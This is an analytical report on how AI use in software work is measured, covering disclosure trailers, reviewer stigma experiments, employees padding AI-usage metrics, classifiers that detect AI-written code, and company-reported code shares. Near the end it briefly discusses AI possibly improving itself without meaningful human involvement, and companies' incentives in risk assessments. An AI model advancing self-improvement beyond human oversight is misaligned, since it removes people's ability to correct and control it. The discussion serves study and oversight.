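The evidence on copyright is thinner. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data almost word for word, and Hora and colleagues note that disclosure helps projects find code that could create legal liability. This could also make contributors reluctant to disclose AI use, since the label marks their code for later inspection. Hora and colleagues studied policies and did not measure how often this worry stops contributors from disclosing.

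Researchers have more directly studied the fear of looking less competent. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer either with or without AI. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average.

The penalty was larger for women and older workers. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, it was 6% for male authors and 13% for female authors, and male engineers who didn't use AI rated women who did 26% lower. Women may therefore have more reason to remove a trailer. If they do so more often, comparing trailers would understate their AI use relative to men's.

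A later experiment found no such penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. The researchers randomly varied whether each piece was labeled as the work of a junior or senior author, and whether its commit message disclosed AI use. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), too little to distinguish from zero. Reviewers did rate authors labeled as junior lower than those labeled as senior for identical code.

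The two results may fit together. Butler and colleagues cite a report by Gai and colleagues, apparently on the same experiment as Acar's, that separates reviewers by their own habits. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among those who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had. In that company 41% had adopted it, while 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. If the penalties for the two kinds of reviewer were the same at both companies, the average penalties would be:

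0.41 × 0.02 + 0.59 × 0.46 ≈ 0.28

0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46 ≈ 0.03

The first is close to the 0.31 that Gai and colleagues report overall, and the second is too small for the Microsoft experiment to detect. So the stigma could shrink to about a ninth of its size just because more reviewers use AI themselves.

Butler and colleagues' Microsoft study may understate the penalty for disclosing AI use, because it did not check whether each reviewer noticed the label. If half of them missed it, the measured penalty would be half the real penalty among those who saw it. At least some did notice, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback when the label was present and in 7 of 236 when it was absent. Thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which Butler and colleagues summarise, also give reason for caution. They found that people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use,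 on tasks from analytics to creative writing. The effect was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who were favourable to technology. Because those experiments measured trust in other kinds of work, the Microsoft result is probably a better guide to code review in companies where nearly everyone uses AI. It is a poor guide to volunteer projects whose maintainers dislike AI.

These experiments all measure how people react to disclosure, not whether people conceal their AI use as a result. Some of the best-known evidence on concealment comes from students. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The usual answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five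 days (Imas, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Chicago Booth Review, 2025).

People will often admit something about their friends that they won't admit about themselves, and Imas thinks the true rate of AI use among the students is close to 90%. When a second survey asked other students why people report less AI use for themselves than for their friends, they mostly cited shame and worries about seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago.

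But the gap could also arise because students overestimate how much their peers use AI, as the broadcaster KQED notes. The wording of the question may also contribute. Imas describes it as asking about a representative friend, so if 60% of students used AI, the typical student would be a user and nearly everyone could truthfully answer yes. The second survey doesn't rule this out because it collected students' opinions about the gap, not records of their AI use. The true figure is probably above 60%, but there is little basis for putting it at 90%.

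Students also have different reasons than developers to hide AI use, since they may be punished for it. The survey therefore can't supply a correction factor for software work, but it does show that a survey can miss a lot of AI use even when respondents have nothing to gain from lying to the researcher.

### Reasons to exaggerate it

Many large technology companies have pushed their staff to use more AI over the past two years. Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. One employee then built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by their use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Together they used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder, which cites reporting by The Information. The leaderboard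 was taken down two days after the story broke, but Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

Engineers at other companies described similar habits in *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. One at Microsoft asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use. This engineer only wanted to avoid standing out as someone who "uses too little AI", and did not care about topping the leaderboard. Microsoft's internal dashboards also tracked the percentage of code written by AI, so the same worry could lead engineers to raise that percentage as well as their token counts.

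At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers their AI spending next to the minimum the company expected, at one point $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. They could also look up what their colleagues had spent, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone aimed for 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if nobody did any more useful work with AI.

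Amazon employees ran trivial tasks through the company's AI tool to climb a leaderboard, according to a Financial Times article cited in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. People may therefore inflate their AI use even when their employer promises not to evaluate them on it.

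These accounts come from a handful of engineers, often anonymous, and can't show how common the practice is. The best measurement comes from outside software. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate its effect. Queries fell by 30%, but about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

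Anyone who saw only the company's logs would have concluded that its staff were losing interest in AI. Software engineers may behave differently, since AI is more useful for their work and they can easily meet a token target with a single long task. But padding can be large enough to distort a company's total, as the 31% figure shows.

In most of these cases people did use AI. An engineer who has an agent build a pointless prototype can truthfully report daily AI use in a survey, and the usage log is accurate too. The exaggeration comes from treating that use as a measure of work done. Much of the padding never reaches a repository, so it inflates usage records and survey answers far more than commit counts.

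Some people may also overstate their use outright. Imas expects the bias in the student survey to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, where employees would say they use it more than their colleagues do. This is plausible, and the same pair of questions could test it among software developers.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

Hiding and exaggerating AI use distort self-reports in opposite directions, but the errors are unlikely to cancel out, even roughly, because they mostly come from different people. A volunteer who sends code to a project whose maintainers are sceptical of AI has reasons to hide using it, while employees with usage targets have reasons to exaggerate.

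Suppose AI helps with half of the volunteers' commits and half of the employees' commits. If the volunteers disclose one in ten of their AI-assisted commits, the public record shows 5%. If the employees round their use up in a survey, they might report 60%. A comparison would find a twelvefold difference where none exists. Misreporting like this could explain some of the large gap between company figures and public marks, in addition to the differences in what each one counts.

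The pressures on developers also change over time, which makes trends harder to measure than if the pressures were constant. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 open-source files devoted to AI policy and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. Each new rule can raise or lower the disclosure rate while real use is also changing quickly. If the stigma fades as more reviewers adopt AI, the disclosure rate will tend to rise along with use, and disclosures will exaggerate the growth in use.

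Companies' push to get staff to use AI seems to have peaked in early 2026. By July, some were rethinking it as costs mounted, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). That month, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year and that an Amazon executive had told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In October, Amazon issued new guidelines that treat AI as central to software development but do not make usage the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

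Usage data from such companies probably overstated growth while the leaderboards were in use, and may have understated it since they were removed. For example, real use might rise from 50% to 55% of tasks in the months after a company abandons its target, while the share that employees report falls from 60% to 55% because they no longer pad it.

A trend in self-reported AI use is reliable only if the bias in the reports stays constant. Constant bias is hard to find in 2025 and 2026, and most published series don't include enough information to check for it.

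### Whether better rules would help

Much of this error seems avoidable. If every tool added the same kind of signature by default, and developers lost nothing by leaving it in, the record of AI use would depend much less on individual choices. Claude Code adds a signature by default and Codex doesn't, and the contrast between them already shows how much difference a default can make.

Some projects have tried to remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, tells contributors that "there is no penalty for using AI tools", but it rejects pull requests if it suspects concealed AI use. Electron asks for an "Assisted-by" trailer and says it doesn't use the information to police anyone. Rules like Deno's make hiding AI use riskier than admitting it, but their effect depends on how well maintainers can spot unmarked AI code.

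Some evidence suggests that this approach could work. The Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with disclosing AI use for writing code at 6.17 out of 7, and Butler and colleagues detected no penalty for disclosure at the company. The mainstream Python projects, whose templates all ask about AI, had far more disclosures than the quantum projects. But the two groups differ in other ways, and rates varied more within each group than between them. Even with a template, the median disclosure rate was only 4.56%, so asking the question doesn't get everyone to answer it. A better test would add the question to the templates of a random half of similar projects and compare disclosure before and after.

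A common disclosure format would also help, but projects are still far from having one. Among the items that policies ask contributors to disclose, 46% are a general description of how they used AI, 32.8% are the name of the agent, and only 13% are the extent of its help. Even if contributors complied fully, their disclosures would therefore seldom show how much of the work AI did.

Rules also can't remove every reason to conceal AI use. Some surveys protect respondents by using a coin flip or other random device to tell some of them to answer yes whatever the truth, so that no single answer exposes anyone. Imas says this works less well when people don't want to admit something even to themselves. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that common remedies can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. A form that promises not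 to punish AI use could have that effect.

The obvious way to reduce exaggeration is to stop rewarding high AI-use numbers. Lowering the target removed most of the padding at the medical-device company. Shopify, which had a token leaderboard in 2025, renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing, and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are building. Amazon closed its leaderboard and revised its guideline for software engineers, but it still says AI metrics count, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). Its engineers therefore still have some reason to keep their numbers up.

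## Estimating AI-written code from the code itself

Researchers can also estimate AI use without relying on self-reports. They train a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on code they know to be AI-written or human-written. The classifier then scores each new piece of code, and the researchers count everything above some threshold as AI-written.

Many individual guesses will be wrong, but researchers can correct the total if they know how often the classifier errs in each direction. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written code that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written code that it leaves unflagged. The flagged code is a mixture of AI code and false alarms:

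flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 30% of functions as AI-written. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%. If its specificity is 85%, the true share is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. An error in sensitivity matters less here. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the true share is about 33%.

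A wrong specificity affects the estimated trend less than the estimated level, as long as the error rates stay constant. If the flagged share rises from 30% to 40%, the true share rises by 12 percentage points at the higher specificity and by 13 at the lower one. Using the wrong specificity could therefore put the level off by nine points but the growth by only about one.

### The study in *Science*

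In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub at the end of 2024. Python is a programming language, and a function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues needed code known to be written by a human or by AI to train the classifier. Most of the human examples date from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. Because coding style changes over time, they added functions from HumanEval, a family of coding tests, for 2022 and 2024. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description, so the two functions in each pair do much the same job. The preliminary version, *Who is using AI to code?*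 (2025), used 4,000 human functions and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o mini.

The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code that converts a function into a list of numbers based on its text, its comments and the way data moves between its variables. On examples not used in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random AI-written function higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

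The team then collected 31 million commits made from 2019 to 2024 by 160,097 developers. About 100,000 of the developers were in the US, and the rest were random samples of 2,000 a year from each of five other countries. The commits yielded 5 million functions. Daniotti and colleagues kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, and corrected the flagged share with the formula above. The resulting share covers only new or heavily rewritten functions, so it leaves out small edits and anything that isn't a function.

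| Country | Preliminary version (2025) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

The published figures for the last five countries are as reported in heise online's *AI in software dev*. France and Germany swapped places between the two versions, so a one-point gap means little. Larger gaps could also mislead if the classifier's specificity differs between countries. In the example above, two groups with the same flagged share came out at 29% and 20%, which are also the figures for the US and India. Nothing suggests that the classifier's errors differ that much between countries, but the comparison assumes that they don't.

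Daniotti et al. found no difference in AI use between men and women. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced. The team also compared each developer's output across quarters. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. This gain came entirely from senior developers, who made 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no significant change. The same increase in AI use was associated with 2.7% more new combinations of libraries, the ready-made packages that programs use.

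These are associations, and a developer might take up AI in the same quarter that a project gets busy. The 3.6% is also a change in the number of commits, not in how fast people work. The classifier might just be flagging the style of productive people. To check this, Daniotti and colleagues reran the analysis on data up to 2021, when nearly every flag must have been false, and found that flags did not significantly predict output. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the 3.6% too low. From the 3.6% figure, the published version estimates that the extra code is worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the US, or $4 billion to $6 billion if the gains apply only to Python.

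I would trust the study's trend more than its level.

The corrected US series starts near zero in 2020, as expected, and jumps after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the classifier were only detecting a change in coding fashion, its estimates would be unlikely to jump at those times. The size of the estimates depends on error rates measured mostly on artificial pairs, in which a model wrote the whole function and nobody edited it. Daniotti et al. found somewhat lower accuracy on code from real chatbot conversations and on code by newer models. The 29% estimate is too low if the classifier misses more AI code in practice than in the tests, and too high if it raises more false alarms.

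They take some confidence from the similar shares of AI-written code that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed. But those claims are self-reports about different code, so the similarity is weak evidence for the estimate.

The 29% estimate is for the end of 2024, before coding agents were widely used. No newer classifier estimate on a similar scale seems to exist.

### Why accuracy decays

A smaller study with newer data shows that a detector can be badly wrong. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight established projects every October from 2021 to 2025. They used DetectCodeGPT, which adds random spaces and line breaks to code and measures how much less predictable the code becomes to a language model, because AI-written code tends to lose more predictability. The share flagged as AI-written fell from 82%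 to 70% in Go-github and from 57% to 38% in Guava, both Google projects. It rose substantially in only one of the eight, from 11% to 22%.

The 82% can't be right, since Copilot had been available only as a preview for a few months. If nearly all of those flags were false, the specificity for Go-github was about 18%, and at that specificity the formula gives a negative AI share for 2025. The error rate must therefore have changed, perhaps because the code changed. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the early figures as AI use and suggest that repetitive code can resemble AI output. Tests, which are often repetitive, made up 62% of the flagged code they sampled from Go-github. Ji and colleagues also suggest that newer models may write code that looks more human.

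New tools are a serious problem even for detectors trained on recent data. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, used accounts and commit trailers to identify those made by five agents, then removed these marks. Their best detector reached an AUC of 0.859 on agents it had trained on. When they left Claude Code out of the training data, the same method scored 0.524 on Claude Code's commits, barely better than guessing. A simpler detector scored 0.702, but with a threshold chosen on the other agents it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, so an estimate based on it would have almost entirely missed the arrival of the most visible agent on GitHub.

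A detector's accuracy can also change when an existing tool's output changes. One detector, trained on commits from June 2025, had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip came when fewer Copilot commits contained the tool's usual message template. A usage estimate from this detector could have fallen and recovered even if real use had stayed the same.

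These detectors rely mostly on the commit message. A typical message from Claude Code has 73 words, while a typical person's has 10. From the code changes alone, the best AUC was 0.716, and it was close to chance among commits of similar size. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026), which identifies which of five agents opened a pull request, also did worse from code than from text, scoring 0.59 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These results are a reason to doubt that the *Science* study's 0.96 would hold for the commits that agents make today, though they don't refute the study, which classified whole functions written by older models.

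People also edit AI output. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had been changed further. Editing can remove the patterns a classifier relies on, and after enough editing there may be no clear answer to who wrote a function.

Commits without AI marks have come to look more like AI-written ones. Between 2020–21 and 2025–26, their messages grew longer and they changed more lines per file. People may be picking up AI's habits, or more of these commits may be unmarked AI work, and the data can't distinguish between the two. This uncertainty also makes retraining harder, because little recent code is known to be human-written. In AIDev, the pull request dataset, 5% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained an explicit reference to an agent.

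### Can a classifier reveal the disclosure rate?

If a classifier measured the true share of AI-assisted commits, dividing the share marked as AI-assisted by it would give the disclosure rate. The scan in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* found marks on 5.32% of commits in July 2026. It is close to meaningless to divide this by the classifier's 29% and conclude that developers disclose about 18% of their AI-assisted work.

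The two estimates are 19 months apart. If the true share of AI-written code has doubled since 2024, the disclosure rate is 9%. The units also differ, because one estimate counts functions and the other counts commits. Suppose every commit contains five new functions and AI writes 29% of functions. If AI writes either all or none of the functions in each commit, it has helped with 29% of commits. If its functions are scattered at random, it has helped with 82% (1 − 0.71^5), and the disclosure rate drops to 6%. The two samples cover different developers and languages. The classifier also counts code from chatbots and editor suggestions, which normally leave no mark, so a low disclosure rate might mostly reflect people's choice of tools rather than any wish to hide AI use.

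No published study appears to have estimated a disclosure rate by running both a classifier and a search for marks of AI use on the same commits. The closest is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which checked 197 repositories of tools for AI agents. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged the README (the introductory document) in 85 of them. Stein's search for trailers, configuration files and other traces of AI found at least one in 24 of those 85 (28%).

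The search found traces of AI coding in 28% of the repositories whose READMEs Pangram flagged as AI-written, and in 28% of all 197 repositories. Pangram flagged 24 of the 55 repositories with traces (44%) and 61 of the 142 without (43%). In this sample, having an AI-written README is essentially unrelated to having traces of AI coding, so the 28% can't be read as a disclosure rate. Stein notes that the two methods measure different things, since many people use a chatbot for documentation and write the code some other way.

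Other researchers have started from projects where AI use seems likely. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories with files that configure AI coding tools, and 3,392 of them (72%) had at least one commit with an AI co-author. In similar samples, the share was 61 to 65%. These are shares of projects, so they can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted commits disclose the use of AI.

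Horikawa and colleagues come closer, because they ran detectors on both marked and unmarked commits. Marked commits made up 5.9% of the total. The best detector flagged half of them and about 6.3% of the unmarked commits, so two-thirds of its flags were on unmarked commits. Those flags could be false alarms, undisclosed AI work or some of each.

The correction formula can't establish how much AI use goes undisclosed, because its result depends too heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate. The detector flagged 8.8% of commits overall. If its real false-alarm rate is 6.3%, the true AI share is 5.9% and developers disclose all of their AI-assisted commits. If the rate is 5.3%, the true share is about 8% and developers disclose roughly three-quarters of them. If it is 7.3%, the true share is below 4%, which is less than the share of commits that carry marks. A commit whose mark was removed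 by researchers may also differ from one whose author chose not to disclose. Someone who deletes a trailer may well rewrite the long message above it, and the detector relies mostly on that message.

Even close inspection may not show whether AI wrote a particular piece of code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of the commits carried an agent's mark. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. To measure disclosure properly, researchers would need commits whose origin they know from another source, such as the coding tool's logs. They could then count how many carry a mark.

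## Usage records and code shares reported by companies

The companies that sell coding agents already hold logs of this kind. When a developer gives Claude Code or Codex a task, the request goes to a model on the provider's servers, so the provider can record when the session took place, how many tokens the model processed, which commands the agent ran and how many lines it changed. Makers of editor tools can also record whether a developer accepted each code suggestion. These records exist whether or not anyone adds a trailer to the commit.

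However, the log records only what happens in the tool. Suppose a developer accepts 200 lines from an agent, later deletes 120 of them by hand, and merges the other 80. The provider's log shows 200 accepted lines, while the employer's repository contains 80. Only someone with access to both could tell that most of the agent's code was deleted.

A provider has no record of what its customers do with a competitor's tool, so fast growth at one provider may partly come from developers who switched from another.

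Logs can't show what would have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are on record, but the four-year figure is a guess. Anthropic offers the case as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company would probably have lived with the errors. METR (2026) has tried to estimate time saved by using session transcripts, and those estimates have the same difficulty.

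### How providers classify conversations

Anthropic's main publication on usage is its Economic Index, a recurring analysis of what people do with Claude. The January 2026 edition drew on about 2 million conversations from the free and paid services, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Anthropic sorts conversations into two broad types, "augmentation" and "automation". In augmentation, the user works with Claude to learn something, refine a task over several turns or get feedback. In automation, the user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, as The Decoder explains.

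The results depend heavily on which customers Anthropic looks at. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat site. By January, augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, while automation still dominated in the API. Anthropic attributes the API result to the API's "programmatic nature". For example, when a program sends Claude a thousand documents to summarise, there is no person in the conversation to ask for revisions.

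Neither type shows how a person and an AI divided the work. A developer might ask for a function, receive it in one reply and then spend an hour testing and rewriting it in an editor. The conversation would look like automation because it wouldn't include that hour of human work. A beginner might go back and forth with Claude ten times and then use the result unchanged, which would look like augmentation even though Claude wrote every line.

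The trend on Claude.ai is also hard to interpret. Suppose half of 100 conversations are automation, and users then move ten of the automated tasks to a coding agent. Of the remaining 90 conversations, 40 are automation, so the share falls from 50% to 44%. Yet people still delegate as many tasks as before, and they may delegate larger ones. The automation share on one product can therefore fall while automation rises overall.

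The June 2026 edition partly addresses this. Anthropic (2026) now reports API results separately from those for chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. It also samples more often and has added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. These are improvements, but a new classifier can make one edition hard to compare with the last unless the company also applies it to the older conversations.

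A model sorts the sessions, so the results depend on its accuracy. The best published check of that accuracy used Claude Code data. In the analysis of about 400,000 sessions, a model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine "modes of work". Anthropic then compared these labels with telemetry, which automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes.

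This is a good check for sessions wrongly labeled as coding, but it can't show how many coding sessions were given another label. Suppose the model labels 500 of 1,000 sessions as coding, and 460 of those (92%) show code changes. If 200 of the other 500 sessions also changed code, the label has missed 200 of 660, or 30%. Some of these omissions would be deliberate, since each session gets only one label and someone repairing a server may edit a file along the way. The telemetry also can't show who made the decisions in a session or whether anyone kept the code.

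Session counts are a poor measure of coding. In the same data, at least 44% of sessions with a tool built for coding were mainly for something else. The main purpose was operating software in 17% of sessions, planning or exploring in 14%, and analysis or prose in 13%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their usage is growing faster than that of other teams. It also reports that they are contributing code faster and running more experiments. Simultaneous sessions make hours of use a misleading measure, because someone who supervises four agents for an hour generates four session-hours. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures.

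In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, "according to our measurements". The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, defined the term and measured the result. The claim may be true, but the company had announced the deadline a year earlier and had a reason to report meeting it.

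The second instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It groups its measures into inputs (such as agent usage relative to the cost of human labour), process and outputs, and lists lines of code changed as an output. Chen and Stratton, who studied hundreds of software firms, instead treat lines of code as an intermediate step towards finished software, and their results suggest that the difference matters a great deal.

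### What the headline figures count

Four company figures appear most often in discussions of how much software work AI does. Anthropic published its code share and eightfold increase in June 2026, and the 26% figure in September.

| Figure | What the company counts | Compared with | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 75% of new code, up from 50% | AI-generated code that engineers approved | Google's new code, unit unspecified | None reported |
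| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | Lines attributed to Claude | All lines merged to production | Internal attribution records, with gaps |
| Anthropic: eight times as much code | Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | The same measure in 2024 | Count of merged lines |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% | AI research and development work led by Claude | All such work at the company | Apparently ratings on a 0-to-5 scale |

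Google's figure is the hardest to interpret. EconoTimes reports that Pichai gave it in a statement on 22 April and said it had been 50% the previous autumn. He doesn't define "generated" in the reported statement, so it's unclear how partly AI-written lines are counted. If a developer types the first half of a line and an editor tool completes it, AI has written half of the characters, but counting lines that contain AI output would attribute the whole line to AI.

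Even with a perfect definition, the rise in Google's share of AI-written code from 50% to 75% wouldn't show whether AI added to what engineers did or replaced some of it. If they wrote the same amount of code by hand in both periods, the total doubled and AI-written code tripled, so AI added to their work. If the total stayed the same, AI-written code grew by only half and replaced half of the handwritten code. Google would need to publish the totals to show which case is closer to the truth.

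Anthropic has disclosed more about how it calculates its code share. It divides the lines that its records attribute to Claude by all lines merged to production, which exclude throwaway scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files generated by other software. For example, if Claude's share is 80% and such files make up 5% of all merged lines, Claude wrote 80 of every 95 lines written by either Claude or a person, or 84%.

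The level is therefore probably about right for what it measures, but the growth is probably somewhat exaggerated. Anthropic puts the share in the "low single digits" before Claude Code became available in February 2025. Its staff were then copying snippets from a chatbot into their editors, and an attribution system would probably have missed many of those lines. Some of the later growth could therefore reflect a switch from pasted code to code that an agent writes directly into a file, which is easier to trace. This could easily explain a few percentage points of the rise to over 80%, but not most of it.

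The eightfold figure is less clearly defined. In one passage, Anthropic says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In another, it says that engineers "on average" ship eight times as much per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 but was already climbing in 2025, so the choice of baseline makes little difference unless it includes 2025.

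The difference between "typical" and "average" could matter more. If nine engineers merge three times as much code as before and a tenth merges 53 times as much, the average is eight times, but the typical engineer's output has only tripled. Heavy users of agents can produce far more code than others, so a few people could pull the average well above the median. Staff padding their code to meet a target is probably a small problem, since Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code.

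### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

The 26% figure is broader than a code share because it covers research as well as programming. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) describes it as part of a set of measures that Anthropic will publish regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

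The scale behind it seems to come from Epoch AI, a research group that has tried to list every task in AI research and development. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far it thinks current AI systems automate the task. The list has an advantage over code shares because it includes work that produces no code. But the ratings are judgements, and combining them into one percentage requires deciding how much each task counts.

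That decision can make the result several times larger or smaller. Consider a hypothetical research team with four tasks. Each week its staff spend 10 hours writing code, 20 running experiments, 30 choosing research directions and 40 analysing results. Claude leads only the coding, which would take the staff 60 hours a week without Claude.

- If every task counts equally, Claude leads 25% of the work.
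- Weighted by the hours that staff now spend, it leads 10%.
- Weighted by the hours that people would need without AI, it leads 40% (60 of 150).

The second method also perversely shrinks coding's share as Claude gets better at it, because people then spend less time coding. A figure like 26% could usefully track change over time if Anthropic keeps the tasks, the weights and the meaning of "leads" fixed, but comparing it with another company's figure would be risky unless both used the same tasks, weights and definition. It also doesn't mean that 26% of research goes ahead without people, because someone can still choose and check work that Claude leads.

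Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much the choice of cases can affect such results. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the suggestion from the best model in April 2026 to be better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic warns that the 64% isn't a like-for-like comparison, but it put the second result in a footnote.

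### The companies' incentives

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell AI coding tools, so reporting a high code share also helps advertise them. If Claude writes most of the code at a leading AI company, customers may conclude that it could write most of theirs, and investors may expect sales to grow. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic released its 80% and eightfold figures while it was preparing to go public and was valued at almost $1 trillion.

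Companies have reasons to report both high and low figures. Anthropic used the same June post to warn that AI may soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and to argue for having the option of a coordinated pause. High figures support that warning, but they could also draw attention from regulators, who may want to base rules on how far a company has automated its research. A company that has to show its models are safe enough to use also has a reason to argue that AI isn't accelerating research very much.

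Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author takes Anthropic's claim to imply that researchers' labour would have to speed up about 40-fold, and thinks about fivefold would be enough. METR (2026) separately reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

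Anthropic's safety policy adds to the pressure by setting a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company appears to have crossed it already, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Such a company benefits from giving customers a high number but using a low one in its risk assessments.

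None of this shows that anyone has falsified a figure. Anthropic published the 80% figure for merged code after its leaders had already been quoting 90% or more for a broader category, and it warned that the eightfold rise overstates the productivity gain. Incentives probably affect which measures a company publishes and how it interprets them more than they affect the counts themselves. This is a reason to trust the precise counts in formal documents more than the conclusions companies draw from them in the same documents.

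### Complete logs and outside checks

Companies can fairly say that their internal records are much more complete than the public ones. Anthropic, for example, owns both the repository and the tool, so it can match a merged line of code to the session that produced it instead of relying on what its engineers choose to disclose. Its records probably miss little code written with rival tools, since its staff have an obvious reason to use Claude.

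This is a strong argument for using internal records to measure one company's code share. But the result still depends on how code share is defined, and Anthropic isn't a typical company. Its staff have early access to the best models and are unusually good at using them, so their code share may show where other companies are heading but not what those companies' current share is.

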